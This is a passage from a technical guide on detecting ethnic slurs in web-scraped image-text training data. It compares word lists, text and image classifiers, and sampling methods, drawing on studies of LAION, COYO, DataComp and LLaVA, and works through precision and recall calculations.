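The caption matters most because it is normally the only text in the record that the model trains on. Matching captions against word lists has enough problems to need its own discussion. A slur in the image's URL is a weaker reason to remove the pair. If the file name contains a slur but the caption reads "funny vintage cartoon", the model won't learn the slur from this pair, but the cartoon may well be racist. Someone should look at the image before the pair is removed, because a museum may have named the file after an old postcard's title.

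Blocking whole sites can remove images that no word list would catch, such as a hateful meme with a harmless-looking caption. However, a LAION record gives the address of the image, not of the page that displayed it. If members of a hate forum post pictures stored on a popular image host, the records give the host's address, so blocking the forum would miss those pictures. Blocking the host would also remove millions of unrelated ones. Site blocks therefore work best against hate sites that store their own images.

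A team can also use the source site to decide what to do with a caption that contains a slur. A slur in a caption from a museum or library catalog is more likely to be part of a title or quotation, so the team could set these captions aside for labeling instead of deleting them with the rest.

A caption's language is useful mainly for avoiding false alarms. For example, a team can apply the German entry for "Bimbo" only to German captions. LAION divided its dataset into an English part, a part in other languages, and a part whose language the software could not determine. The English part has only about 40% of the pairs, so a team that searches only there leaves most of the dataset unchecked. Short captions, including those that are little more than a slur, are likely to end up in the undetermined part. It makes sense to search that part with the word lists for all languages and accept more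 false alarms.

### Deleting rows from a table of links

LAION publishes a table of links rather than the images themselves, so it can remove an image-text pair by deleting one row. The largest example is Re-LAION-5B, a revised edition of LAION-5B. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the original dataset contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION took it offline and released the revised edition in August 2024.

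LAION (2024) describes how the team found the links without opening any images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. LAION had computed hashes for its images in early 2023, and child-protection organizations supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links. Comparing the two lists produced the 2,236 matches that LAION removed. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch reported because they might expose private information about children.

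LAION then used the metadata to remove many more pairs. It had noticed that nearly all the matched images had safety scores above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely to be sexual. For an edition called "research", it deleted pairs that had a score above 0.95 and matched keywords recommended by child-protection organizations. This removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the original dataset. For a stricter edition, "research-safe", it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to remove most sexual content, which brought the total removed to about 176 million pairs, or 3%.

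None of these steps targeted slurs, though some captions with slurs were presumably removed because their images were sexual. A developer's statement that a model was trained on the cleaned version of LAION therefore does not mean that the data was filtered for slurs.

LAION's way of distributing the changes would work for slurs, however. People who have the old table can compare it with the new one and delete every row that is missing from the new one. Tens of millions of rows are missing, so nobody can tell from the comparison which few thousand lead to illegal images. If a team that removes slurs publishes a new edition that differs from the old one only in the pairs with slurs, anyone can extract a collection of racist captions and pictures. Releasing the change together with other removals would make this harder.

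### Why old copies persist

Deleting a row changes only the published table. It doesn't affect images people have already downloaded, smaller datasets they have made from the old version, or models they have trained. LAION urged everyone to switch to the new edition, just as MIT had asked people to delete Tiny Images, but neither could force them to.

ImageNet's history suggests that many people don't switch to a cleaned edition. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 ImageNet-trained models in a widely used library of image models. Only one used the cleaned 2021 edition, even though 20 were newer than that edition. Another 24 used the 2011 edition, which the official website no longer offered. Most of the others used Google's or Microsoft's in-house versions, which still contained the deleted categories. The survey covers one library up to 2023, so it doesn't show what all developers do, but the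 result is too lopsided to be a sampling accident.

Correcting ImageNet would leave copies of the labels in other datasets. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe labels in Tencent ML-Images, which takes its categories from the same source.

Anyone evaluating a model should therefore ask which dataset and which edition its developers used. For the full ImageNet, the number of categories is a quick check. The cleaned edition has 19,167, the 2011 edition and Microsoft's version have 21,841, and Google's has 21,843. For a web dataset, developers should record the release date and any rows they deleted.

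### Selecting pairs with a list of concepts

The methods described so far remove pairs from a full dataset. For CLIP, OpenAI instead admitted a pair only if its text matched one of about 500,000 search terms. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), which introduced MetaCLIP, reconstructs this procedure and reports that it improves the data. On a test of recognizing ImageNet's categories, a model trained on 400 million unselected English pairs was right 57.4% of the time. Selecting pairs that matched the list raised this to 60.8%. Also limiting the number of pairs per term, so that common terms don't crowd out rare ones, raised it to 65.5%. Training on the original CLIP data gave 63.4%, and training on LAION-400M gave 60.0%.

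These results measure object recognition, so they don't show whether the method keeps slurs out. Because it selects captions using a list of concepts, though, it avoids one problem with LAION's CLIP filter, which can favor a caption containing a slur if CLIP has learned to associate the slur with the people in the picture.

But the list itself can contain slurs. According to *Demystifying CLIP Data*, it has four parts: all WordNet entries, words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often occur together, and titles of Wikipedia articles that enough people search for. The WordNet entries bring back the slurs that ImageNet's curators had removed. The other parts probably add more, because Wikipedia has articles about slurs and quotes them in articles about history, books and films.

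If a slur is on the list, limiting the number of pairs per term can make it more prominent than it was on the web. CLIP's limit was 20,000. With that limit, the chance that a term keeps a given matching caption is

min(1, 20,000 / n)

where n is the number of captions that match the term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dog" matches 20 million captions and a slur matches 10,000. Each dog caption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection through "dog", while every caption with the slur gets in. The web data had 2,000 dog captions for each one with the slur, and the selected data has about two. The same rule that helps a model learn about rare birds also helps it learn rare slurs.

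Deleting the slur from the list helps but doesn't keep it out of the dataset. A caption needs to match only one term, and the rest of its text can be anything. Take the caption "[slur] asleep on a bench", and suppose that "asleep" matches 200,000 captions and "bench" matches 2 million. The caption then has a 10% chance of entering through "asleep" and a 1% chance through "bench". If the software makes a separate random choice for each term, the chance that at least one of them admits the caption is

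1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 0.109

or about 11%, ignoring "on" and "a", which are so common that they add almost nothing. With the slur on the list, the chance was 100%. So in this example, cleaning the list would remove about nine out of ten such captions. It would remove none that also contain a rare approved term, such as the name of a small town, because that term admits everything it matches.

A stricter rule would admit a caption only if every word in it is on the list. With a cleaned list, this would exclude captions containing known slurs and most misspellings of them. It would also exclude captions with unusual surnames, product names or foreign words, which are often the most informative part of a caption. ALIGN's rule against rare words was a much looser version of this rule.

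Cleaning a concept list is still worth doing because it takes much less work than searching the captions. At two seconds per term, one person could read 500,000 terms in about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Yang and colleagues published the identifiers of the 1,593 labels they classed as unsafe, which would be a good starting point for the part of the list that comes from WordNet. The reviewer would first have to separate the slurs from sensitive labels such as "Asian", which should stay on the list.

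Checking the metadata for offensive terms is a much larger job for MetaCLIP 2, a 2025 version that draws on Wikipedia and WordNet-like databases in more than 300 languages. It matches captions against a separate list for each language, so a reviewer who reads only English could check just one list.

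## Matching word lists against captions

The simplest way to search captions for slurs is to flag every caption that contains a term from a fixed word list.

An ordinary computer can match 10 million captions against a list of a few thousand terms in minutes. The same list and software always give the same result, and anyone can read the list to see what it will flag, which nobody can do with a trained model. Most failures happen because a team uses a list made for another purpose or matches it carelessly.

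### Choosing the lists

The best-known list is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which contains terms that the stock-photo company kept out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The editors chose terms by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The list covers 27 languages.

A broad list does little harm in a search box, because people can still type a word that the software doesn't suggest. In a training dataset, the same word can get a picture removed, but developers adopted the list anyway. To build its text dataset C4, Google dropped every web page that contained a listed word, which removed many harmless pages about minorities, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The list is also poorly suited to finding ethnic slurs. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice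 in Language Models*, describe it as a list of sexual vocabulary.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, records a change to Shutterstock's list in August 2024, but 102 reported issues were still open in March 2025. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges many public lists, describes Shutterstock's list as no longer maintained, which is slightly too harsh. The successor covers 75 languages and has 12,996 English entries, many of them spelling variants. It puts 51 doubtful words in a separate file, with categories such as "historical", "medical" and "sexual orientation", so users can decide on each one.

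HurtLex began as a list of over 1,000 Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and racism and sorted into 17 categories. Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018), in *Hurtlex*, linked these words to dictionary senses, discarded the harmless senses and translated the rest into 53 languages. Their "conservative" version includes only offensive senses. An "inclusive" version adds words that are insulting only as metaphors or that merely have negative associations.

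The categories matter because a team that used all of De Mauro's list would mostly find words like "thief". Ethnic slurs make up less than 4% of the list, and the rest includes words for animals, plants, occupations and crimes. When the researchers searched about 6,000 Italian tweets about immigrants and minorities, 45% contained a word from the crime category and only 7% contained one from the ethnic-slur category.

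Sorting words by sense also has limited benefit. The Italian word "finocchio" can mean fennel, a station on the Rome metro or, offensively, a gay man. The researchers could reject the metro station sense when they built the list, but software that compares spellings will still flag a photograph whose caption names the station.

Hatebase was the largest project aimed specifically at hate speech. It started in 2013 with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian nonprofit that hoped to use hate speech as an early warning of mass violence. Its vocabulary covered nationality, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics in more than 95 languages, according to Hatebase's *The Platform*. Hatebase retired the service in 2022, deleted its user data and left the website online as an archive. Extracts still circulate, including a refined list of racist and misogynist terms that Stranisci and colleagues tested,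 but nobody adds new slurs to the original.

IFTAS, a trust-and-safety organization, keeps a directory of other public lists, including one of slurs from the social network Bluesky. A team will probably need to combine several lists. It should then read every term and keep only those its policy covers. At two seconds each, one person could read all 12,996 English entries in *LDNOOBW V2* in about seven hours.

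### The lists behind COYO-700M

The South Korean company Kakao Brain released COYO-700M in 2022. According to the *Dataset Card for COYO-700M*, the company collected about 10 billion pairs of images and alt-text from Common Crawl and kept 747 million. It removed small images, images with high scores for sexual content, and captions that weren't in English, had fewer than three words or appeared more than ten times. It also removed every caption containing a "NSFW" word from any of three public sources: profanity_filter, better_profanity and google_twunter_lol.

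The first two are software packages for censoring text, and the third is a list of words from an old Google search project. A COYO user reported on the project's GitHub page that the lists contained words that were not profanity. The profanity_filter list included "lesbian", "gay" and "queer", and better_profanity added the plurals. If Kakao Brain used the lists unchanged, as the dataset card implies, it removed every caption containing any of these words.

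The user found other harmless words. Two of the lists contained "god", which could remove pictures of Hindu statues. Some had "menstruation" and "tampon". They also had "pawn" and "seaman", presumably because people type them in place of "porn" and "semen" to get past chat filters. Blocking them makes some sense in a chat program, but people who write alt-text don't expect a filter, so a caption with "pawn" is probably about chess or a pawn shop.

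The user proposed reading the lists thoroughly, consulting the people whom ambiguous words describe, and releasing a version 1.1 with the harmless pairs restored. The dataset card still names all three lists and mentions no corrected version. Ecosyste.ms recorded in April 2025 that the repository had not changed since November 30, 2022.

The card doesn't give the number of captions this step removed, so the size of the loss is unknown. Newer datasets can inherit the loss even if they replace the captions. Aubin and colleagues took 18.5 million of MONET's images from COYO and wrote new captions for them, but the images COYO had dropped were already missing. MONET takes even more images from LAION-2B-en, which had no such word filter, so those probably make up for part of the loss.

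The case is also an argument for word lists, because the user could find the mistake thanks to the lists being public and readable. Kakao Brain also scored images with two models for detecting sexual content, and no one could find a similar mistake in those models by reading them.

### Cleaning and splitting the captions

Software compares characters, so it misses a slur if the caption stores the letters differently from the list. Before matching, a program should convert web codes to ordinary characters, store each accented letter in one standard way, reduce repeated spaces to one and change capitals to lowercase.

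COYO's cleaning apparently didn't convert HTML codes back into characters. A cleaned caption on its dataset card still contains `valentine&#39;s day roses`, where `&#39;` stands for an apostrophe. This code does no harm, but others can break up a word. If a caption stores "café" as `caf&eacute;`, software that splits text at punctuation will turn it into "caf" and "eacute". It would miss a French slur with an accent for the same reason.

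Removing too much information from the text before matching causes false matches. Lowercasing makes it harder to distinguish the first name Paddy, the rice field, and the insult for Irish people. Removing accents turns *špic*, the Czech word for a spitz dog, into an English slur for Hispanic people.

In *RedCaps*, Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) collected about 12 million image-text pairs from the discussion site Reddit. They changed the captions to lowercase and removed accents, emojis, non-Latin characters and anything in brackets before searching for the terms on a common blocklist. This order works because their dataset contains the cleaned captions. If a team cleaned only a working copy and trained on the originals, the search would miss any slur in brackets, and the model would still train on it.

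The program then splits the caption into words. Splitting only at spaces can miss a slur that comes right before a comma or between underscores in a file name. According to its documentation, the *better_profanity* package splits at most punctuation but not at quotation marks, so a slur in quotation marks may stay attached to them and fail to match. Hashtags are also a problem because they join several words into one.

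Some filters remove spaces to catch slurs that people have spelled out letter by letter. This creates new matches across word boundaries. "Two people on a beach", for example, becomes "twopeopleonabeach", which contains an old slur for Italians.

### Matching whole words and their forms

Substring matching searches for a listed term anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. Programmers call the resulting false matches the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. The *badwords* package, which is based on the same Google list that COYO used, includes a warning about this problem.

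Substring matching works especially badly for ethnic slurs because many are short. The word "raccoon" contains a slur for Black people, "spice" contains one for Hispanic people, and "snigger" contains the N-word. Some slurs are shortened names of nationalities, so a substring search for them also flags "Japan" and "Pakistan". A filter meant to protect Japanese and Pakistani people would then remove nearly every caption that names their countries.

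Researchers still use this method to filter image-text datasets. For *Chitrakshara*, Khan, Faraz and colleagues (2026) collected 193 million images from web pages in 11 Indian languages. They searched each image's file name and alt-text for NSFW words, including as parts of longer words, and removed the whole page if they found one. A page has about four images on average. If their word list includes "sex", they would remove any page with an image whose alt-text mentions Sussex.

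Matching only whole words avoids these mistakes, but it also misses plurals and other forms of a slur. The profanity_filter package tries to detect derived words automatically, according to Ecosyste.ms' *profanity-filter*. But automatic rules can flag harmless words. For example, a crude rule that strips a final "y" turns "spicy" into a slur.

Writing out the forms of each slur is safer, and it is quick in English because most slurs are nouns with one plural. Languages with more word endings need much longer lists. *LDNOOBW V2* has 12,639 Polish entries, nearly as many as for English, because it includes grammatical variants. The better_profanity package similarly expands 317 base words into a list of 106,992 by adding disguised spellings, but it still misses a word if someone doubles its last letter.

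### Phrases and exceptions

Some slurs consist of two words that are harmless separately, so the program has to look for the whole phrase. The better_profanity package can't do this reliably because, according to its documentation, it doesn't recognize entries with separators other than spaces, such as "s & m". Even an exact match can be innocent. For example, one slur for Arabs also literally describes someone who rides in camel races.

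The more common problem is a harmless phrase that contains a slur as a separate word. Whole-word matching would flag every caption that names the Maine Coon, a popular cat breed, because "coon" is also a slur for Black people. It would also flag captions that name the actor Dick Van Dyke, because "dyke" is a slur for lesbians.

An exception list can prevent false matches. The program first sets aside approved phrases such as "Maine Coon", then searches the rest of the caption for slurs. The exception should cover only the phrase, because if "Maine Coon" exempted the entire caption, a racist joke about the cat's owner would also pass.

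Exceptions work less well for words with many harmless uses. *Fietje* (2024) kept "zak" on the word list for its Dutch text dataset because it can be an insult, although it usually means "bag". Losing harmless text was acceptable because the goal was a small amount of high-quality text. In a dataset of product photographs with Dutch captions, the same choice would remove many photographs of bags, and listing every kind of bag as an exception would be impractical.

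### From a match to a decision

COYO, C4 and Chitrakshara all removed an item after a single match, a rule that treats the N-word and "pawn" alike. A better approach is to sort the terms into two groups in advance. If a term is an insult in nearly every use, a match is enough to apply the policy's default treatment, such as a new caption. If a term has common harmless meanings, a match should only send the caption to a person or a classifier. *LDNOOBW V2* similarly recommends that developers use its lists as one sign of quality among several.

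The metadata label should record the matched term, its position, the version of the list and any exception the program applied. If a reviewer later strikes a term from the list, the team can restore the pairs it removed because of that term without repeating the whole search. Such labels would have made the mistake in COYO much easier to correct.

### How changes to a list affect precision and recall

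Suppose a dataset has 10 million captions, and 5,000 of them use a slur as an insult. A word list flags 20,000 captions, including 4,000 of these 5,000. Its precision is 4,000 / 20,000 = 20%, and its recall is 4,000 / 5,000 = 80%. Deleting everything the list flags would remove 16,000 harmless image-text pairs and leave 1,000 insulting captions in the dataset.

The team now adds to its list the slur that is also part of "Maine Coon". This flags another 10,100 captions, of which only 100 are insulting. An exception for the breed's name then clears 9,500 harmless captions. Finally, to keep historical postcards and signs, the team ignores matches in any caption containing "vintage". This clears 6,000 harmless captions, but also 200 insulting ones, because sellers of racist postcards call them vintage too.

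| Version of the list | Flagged | True cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20.0% | 80% |
| With the ambiguous term added | 30,100 | 4,100 | 13.6% | 82% |
| With the exception for "Maine Coon" | 20,600 | 4,100 | 19.9% | 82% |
| With the exception for "vintage" | 14,400 | 3,900 | 27.1% | 78% |

The exception for the cat breed is worthwhile because it doesn't reduce recall. The exception for "vintage" trades some recall for precision. Adding a term raises a list's precision only if the term's precision on the newly flagged captions is higher than the list's current precision. The ambiguous term in this example has a precision of about 1%, so adding it lowered the list's precision.

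At five seconds per caption, a person could read all 20,000 captions that the original list flagged in about 28 hours, which would be well worth doing for a dataset of this size. If the list flagged the same share of the 2.32 billion captions in LAION-2B-en, reading all 4.6 million flagged captions would take about 6,400 hours, so a team would have to check a sample.

### Reviewing a sample

Estimating precision is fairly easy. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen captions from the 20,000 and find 80 insults, precision is about 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. They should also read some matches for every term, because a random sample may contain few or no matches for rare terms. A term whose matches are nearly all harmless needs an exception or should come off the list.

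For RedCaps, Desai and colleagues reported the precision of their two image filters but not of their blocklist, which removed about 24,000 pairs. They checked 5,000 randomly chosen images flagged by each filter. Only 32% of the images flagged by the face detector contained real faces, and only about 1% of those flagged by the other detector were sexual. For the blocklist, they noted that string matching is deterministic, so it finds the same words every time, but those words could still be harmless. They acknowledged that the list might remove reclaimed slurs but considered this acceptable because they didn't intend RedCaps to describe people.

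Reviewers also need a clear question. Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators whether they would remove a sentence, and what harm could come from keeping or removing it. The annotators agreed on 85% of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by two word lists and two classifiers. The second figure pools all four filters, and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so it doesn't estimate the lists' precision. But it suggests that a team shouldn't assume a flagged sentence is harmful. Having two people read each caption would also show which terms need a clearer policy.

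Recall is much harder to estimate. In the invented dataset, the original list leaves 9.98 million captions unflagged, and about one in 10,000 of these (1,000 in total) is insulting. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged captions would most likely contain no insulting ones, so the team might wrongly conclude that the list had caught everything. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged captions to find about ten that the list missed.

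It takes less work to collect known cases from other sources and count how many the list catches. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this for a blocklist of terms about dangerous AI, using 529 documents that researchers had labeled by hand, 230 of which the list was supposed to catch. However, the researchers designed the list to catch all 230. A list adjusted to fit its test cases will usually do worse on new ones, so a team should set aside some cases and not look at them while editing the list.

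The test cases should cover each targeted group separately. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested moderation on the streaming site Twitch with two collections of hate speech. The initial word filter accounted for 37.4% of the recall for hate speech about Black people, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims. The N-word probably explains much of this difference, because it is common and easy to list. A similar list for captions could have decent overall recall and still miss most of the slurs against a smaller group.

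## Scoring captions and images with classifiers

Unlike a word list, a classifier scores the whole caption, so it can flag hostility in ordinary words and sometimes pass a harmless quotation.

### From a caption to a score

A typical text classifier splits a caption into words and parts of words, and a language model turns these into a list of numbers that represents the caption. For each category, such as "insult" or "threat", the classifier multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. It then converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

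score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −3 gives 0.05. Training on texts that people have labeled adjusts the weights until the texts labeled as insults get high insult scores and the others get low ones.

Toxicity classifiers are usually trained on comments rather than captions. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on comments from online forums, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Annotators had marked whether each comment contained profanity, insults, threats or negative remarks about someone's identity.

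A caption that scores 0.9 strongly resembles comments that annotators objected to, but the score is not a 90% probability that the caption contains a slur. Slurs are probably much rarer in captions than in the comments used to train the classifier, so most captions with that score could be harmless.

### Choosing a threshold

A team has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a caption. Lowering the threshold catches more slurs but also flags more harmless captions.

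Small changes in a classifier's threshold can greatly change how much data remains. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filtering C4, Google's dataset of web text, by Perspective toxicity scores. Removing pages that scored above 0.2 left 85% of them, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. The experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* used Perspective thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. Knowing that a developer filtered its data with Perspective is therefore of little use without knowing the threshold.

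*DataComp* (2023) gives similar figures for image captions. The project's researchers filtered the captions in CommonPool, their collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, with Detoxify, an open-source classifier for toxic comments. Its multilingual version gives each caption seven scores, and the researchers discarded a pair if any of them exceeded 0.1. They compared this threshold with 0.01 on a million captions:

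| Category | Captions above 0.01 | Captions above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Obscene | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Identity attack | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Insult | 35.0% | 1.4% |
| Threat | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Sexually explicit | 2.0% | 1.0% |

At a threshold of 0.01, the insult score alone would have removed over a third of the captions. At a threshold of 0.1, all seven scores together removed between 3.6% and 7.3%, depending on how much they overlapped. Identity attack is the category closest to ethnic slurs, but it accounts for at most one in twelve of the removed captions. The rest were removed because of other scores, though a slur can also raise the general toxicity score.

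The researchers had no labeled captions to test against, so they chose a threshold of 0.1 by reading examples. They noticed that some offensive captions still passed and that the classifier had trouble with multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo. Lowering the threshold further caused too many false alarms. The filter's precision and recall for slurs are unknown.

A team can estimate precision and recall for each threshold by dividing its captions into score bands and labeling a few hundred from each. Suppose the band from 0.9 to 1 has 12,000 captions, and 60 of 200 labeled ones use a slur as an insult. The whole band then has about 3,600 such captions. Adding up the bands' estimates gives the totals needed for both measures. The lowest bands need the largest samples because they contain most of the captions. If a sample of 200 from a band of 9 million included one such caption, the estimate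 for the band would be 45,000, but it would be nearly worthless because it is based on a single caption.

### Why most flagged captions are harmless

Consider again the invented dataset of 10 million captions, 5,000 of which use a slur as an insult. A classifier with 90% recall finds 4,500 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995,000 captions (its false-positive rate), it adds about 99,950 harmless ones. Its precision is

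4,500 / (4,500 + 99,950) = 4.3%

About 24 of every 25 flagged captions would be harmless. The next table adds a lower and a higher threshold, also with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | True cases flagged | Harmless captions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 3% | 4,750 | 299,850 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,995 | 23.1% |

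The original word list in this example had 20% precision and 80% recall. Its precision was higher than the classifier's at a threshold of 0.5 because the list wrongly flagged only 0.16% of harmless captions. Most captions contain no listed word, so a list can't flag them, whereas a classifier can give any caption a high score.

Classifiers are therefore more useful for checking a list's matches than for searching the whole dataset. The list flagged 20,000 captions, including 4,000 true cases. If the classifier confirms 90% of those, 3,600 remain. Its false-positive rate will be much higher than 1% on the 16,000 harmless matches, since they all contain a suspicious word. Even if the rate is 20%, the classifier wrongly confirms only 3,200 of them, and precision rises to 3,600 / 6,800, or 53%. Recall, however, falls from 80% to 72%.

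A classifier can also look for the 1,000 insulting captions that the list missed. If it finds 900 of them, they will be mixed with nearly 100,000 false alarms. Deleting everything it flags would be wasteful, and reading it all would take about 140 hours at five seconds per caption. Reviewers could start with the highest scores and stop when they rarely find an insult. They can then add the slurs they find to the word list, which will catch the remaining captions with the same terms.

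### Why a hate score is not a slur detector

These calculations assume that the classifier detects slurs, but most available classifiers detect toxicity or hate, which a caption can contain without a slur.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, used pysentimiento, an open-source toolkit with a classifier trained to detect racism and misogyny. It gives three scores: "hateful" for hate speech, "targeted" for whether the text is aimed at specific people or a group in general, and "aggressive" for aggression or violence. One caption from LAION-400M, a political headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to "illegal immigrants" and that tax increases would destroy jobs, got a hateful score of 0.902. A pornographic caption about a slave and a mistress got 0.967. Some people would consider the headline hateful, but neither caption contains an ethnic slur.

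Classifiers are also likely to miss slurs in short captions. In "[slur] woman at a market, 1950s", every other word is neutral, so if the slur was rare in the classifier's training comments, nothing else in the caption will raise the score. A word list that includes the slur will catch this caption. Lists probably have the greatest advantage over classifiers with old or regional ethnic slurs.

A team could train its own classifier on captions labeled according to its policy. The classifier would need many examples of quotations, place names and harmless double meanings to learn to distinguish them from insults. Randomly chosen captions would contain almost none of these, so the team should take most of its training examples from captions that match a word list.

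### Measuring hate in two LAION datasets

Birhane and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to find out whether a larger dataset also has a higher proportion of hateful captions. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and the 128 files in LAION-2B-en, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions.

They scored every caption with pysentimiento and defined the Hate Content Rate as the percentage with a score above a threshold *t*:

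HCR(t) = 100 × (captions with a score above t) / (captions in the sample)

The rate can be based on any one of the three scores. For their main comparison, the researchers counted a caption if any of the three scores was above 0.5.

The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M (about 9,500 captions in the sample) and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (about 44,000). The hateful score alone gives the same two rates, so the other two scores apparently flagged almost no additional captions.

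The difference between these rates is an increase of about 15%, but the paper's headline figure is 12.26%. This is because the researchers allowed for chance in the sampling. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which were 0.292–0.304% for the smaller dataset and 0.341–0.347% for the larger one. Then they compared the two nearest ends, the top of the first interval and the bottom of the second:

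(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 = 12.2%

With unrounded numbers, the result is 12.26%. It is a deliberately cautious estimate of the increase.

The larger dataset's higher rates don't come from a few unusual files. For hateful speech, the rates ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% across the smaller dataset's files and from 0.297% to 0.382% across the larger one's. These ranges overlap, but the averages clearly differ, and the same is true of targeted and aggressive speech. The larger dataset also had higher rates at every threshold, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5.

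The larger dataset's size may not have caused the increase. Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but they compared only two datasets, which also differ in other ways. They note that LAION lowered its CLIP threshold for the larger dataset and may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. A larger dataset collected with the original threshold from the same kinds of pages might not have had a higher rate of hateful content.

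The confidence intervals also cover only sampling error, not the classifier's mistakes. Since pysentimiento flagged 0.344% of the captions, its false-positive rate on them can't be much higher than that, which is far below the 1% in the invented example. But if it wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless captions, most of the captions it flags are still harmless. The researchers didn't measure its precision on captions. If LAION-2B-en has more political headlines like the one about immigrants, a higher share of its captions could be flagged even if it contains no more slurs.

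The researchers acknowledge that they used only one classifier and know of no research on how its results vary with topic or type of English. Such variation matters because hate classifiers often rate African American English as more abusive than other English. The researchers recommend repeating the comparison with other classifiers. Having people label a sample of the flagged captions would help at least as much.

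The Hate Content Rate is better for comparing versions of a dataset than for estimating how many slurs it contains. A team could use it to check whether a new batch of captions is worse than the last, as long as the classifier and threshold stay the same. It shouldn't assume that an old rate applies to new data. An estimate for LAION-2B-en based on the rate in LAION-400M would have been too low by at least 860,000 captions.

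### What an image filter leaves behind

LAION computes its safety score from the image alone and recommends removing images that score 0.5 or higher. Birhane and colleagues checked how well this filter removes hateful captions from their LAION-2B-en sample. The hateful score was above 0.5 for 6.25% of captions paired with unsafe images and 0.24% of captions paired with safe images.

Hateful captions were about 26 times as common with unsafe images as with safe ones, probably because many pornographic captions are misogynistic or racist. But there are so many more safe images that the image filter would leave roughly two-thirds of the flagged captions in the dataset, based on these figures and the overall rate of 0.344%. The correlation between the image score and the hateful score was only 0.227, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also read examples and found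 captions about sexual violence against women that accompanied inoffensive images.

One recommendation is to publish the raw scores of several text and image classifiers instead of a single "safe" or "unsafe" tag. The developer of a model that illustrates children's stories could then choose a stricter threshold than the developer of a stock-photo generator. *DataComp* reports calculating a text score for every pair but omitting it from the released metadata. Anyone who wants a stricter filter has to score the captions again, and the pairs that the original filter removed by mistake are missing from the dataset.

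### Cleaning LLaVA's training data

*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of filter to a dataset of 558,000 English image-text pairs used for the first stage of training LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images.

For the captions, the researchers used Toxic-BERT, which comes from the same project as DataComp's text classifier. They flagged captions with a toxicity score above 0.8, a much higher threshold than DataComp's 0.1. This flagged 892 captions, about one in 630.

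For the images, they used LlavaGuard, a model that compares an image with a written safety policy. The policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity and weapons, and allows exceptions for educational and artistic images. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images and gave a category and a reason for each. The researchers then used a language model, Command R+, to review these explanations and remove false alarms, which left 7,111 images. Reviewing an explanation takes less computation than examining the image again, but it can't correct an explanation that misdescribes the image.

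The two filters together flagged 7,531 pairs, and the researchers removed all of them. The overlap is therefore

7,111 + 892 − 7,531 = 472

Only 472 pairs had both a flagged image and a flagged caption. The image filter alone would have missed 420 of the 892 flagged captions, or 47%. The text filter alone would have missed 6,639 of the flagged images. This supports using both filters, although some of the disagreement may come from the high text threshold and from mistakes by either filter.

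The cleaning removed 1.3% of the dataset, but Kanjula and colleagues didn't train a model on the cleaned data to see whether its behavior improved. They left checking the filters' accuracy to future work and didn't report how many of the removed captions contained slurs. One person could have read all 892 flagged captions in little more than an hour, which would have shown the caption filter's precision and the number of slurs it found.

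### Checking the text and image together

Separate text and image filters miss pairs that are offensive only in combination. A photograph of a Black politician and the caption "an ape in a suit" are each harmless alone but form a racist insult together, and neither filter processes both. Similarly, "coconut" and "banana" are insults only when they describe a person.

The image can also show that a suspicious caption is harmless. If the caption contains "coon" and the picture shows a long-haired cat, the word almost certainly refers to the Maine Coon breed. Checking the caption and image together can therefore improve precision as well as recall, and it suits a policy based on what a model would learn from the pair.

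In 2023, Birhane and colleagues found no method for scoring images and captions together that was general enough for a dataset like LAION. Existing work dealt with special cases such as memes and cyberbullying. Models that take an image and text together now make joint scoring much easier. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), for example, is a classifier with 4 billion parameters that accepts text, images and a custom written policy. A team could give it the image, the caption and the policy's definitions, and ask whether the caption uses a slur for the people shown.

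The team would have to test NVIDIA's model on their own image-text pairs first, because it is a general safety classifier, and checking requests to a chatbot is a different task from judging alt-text.

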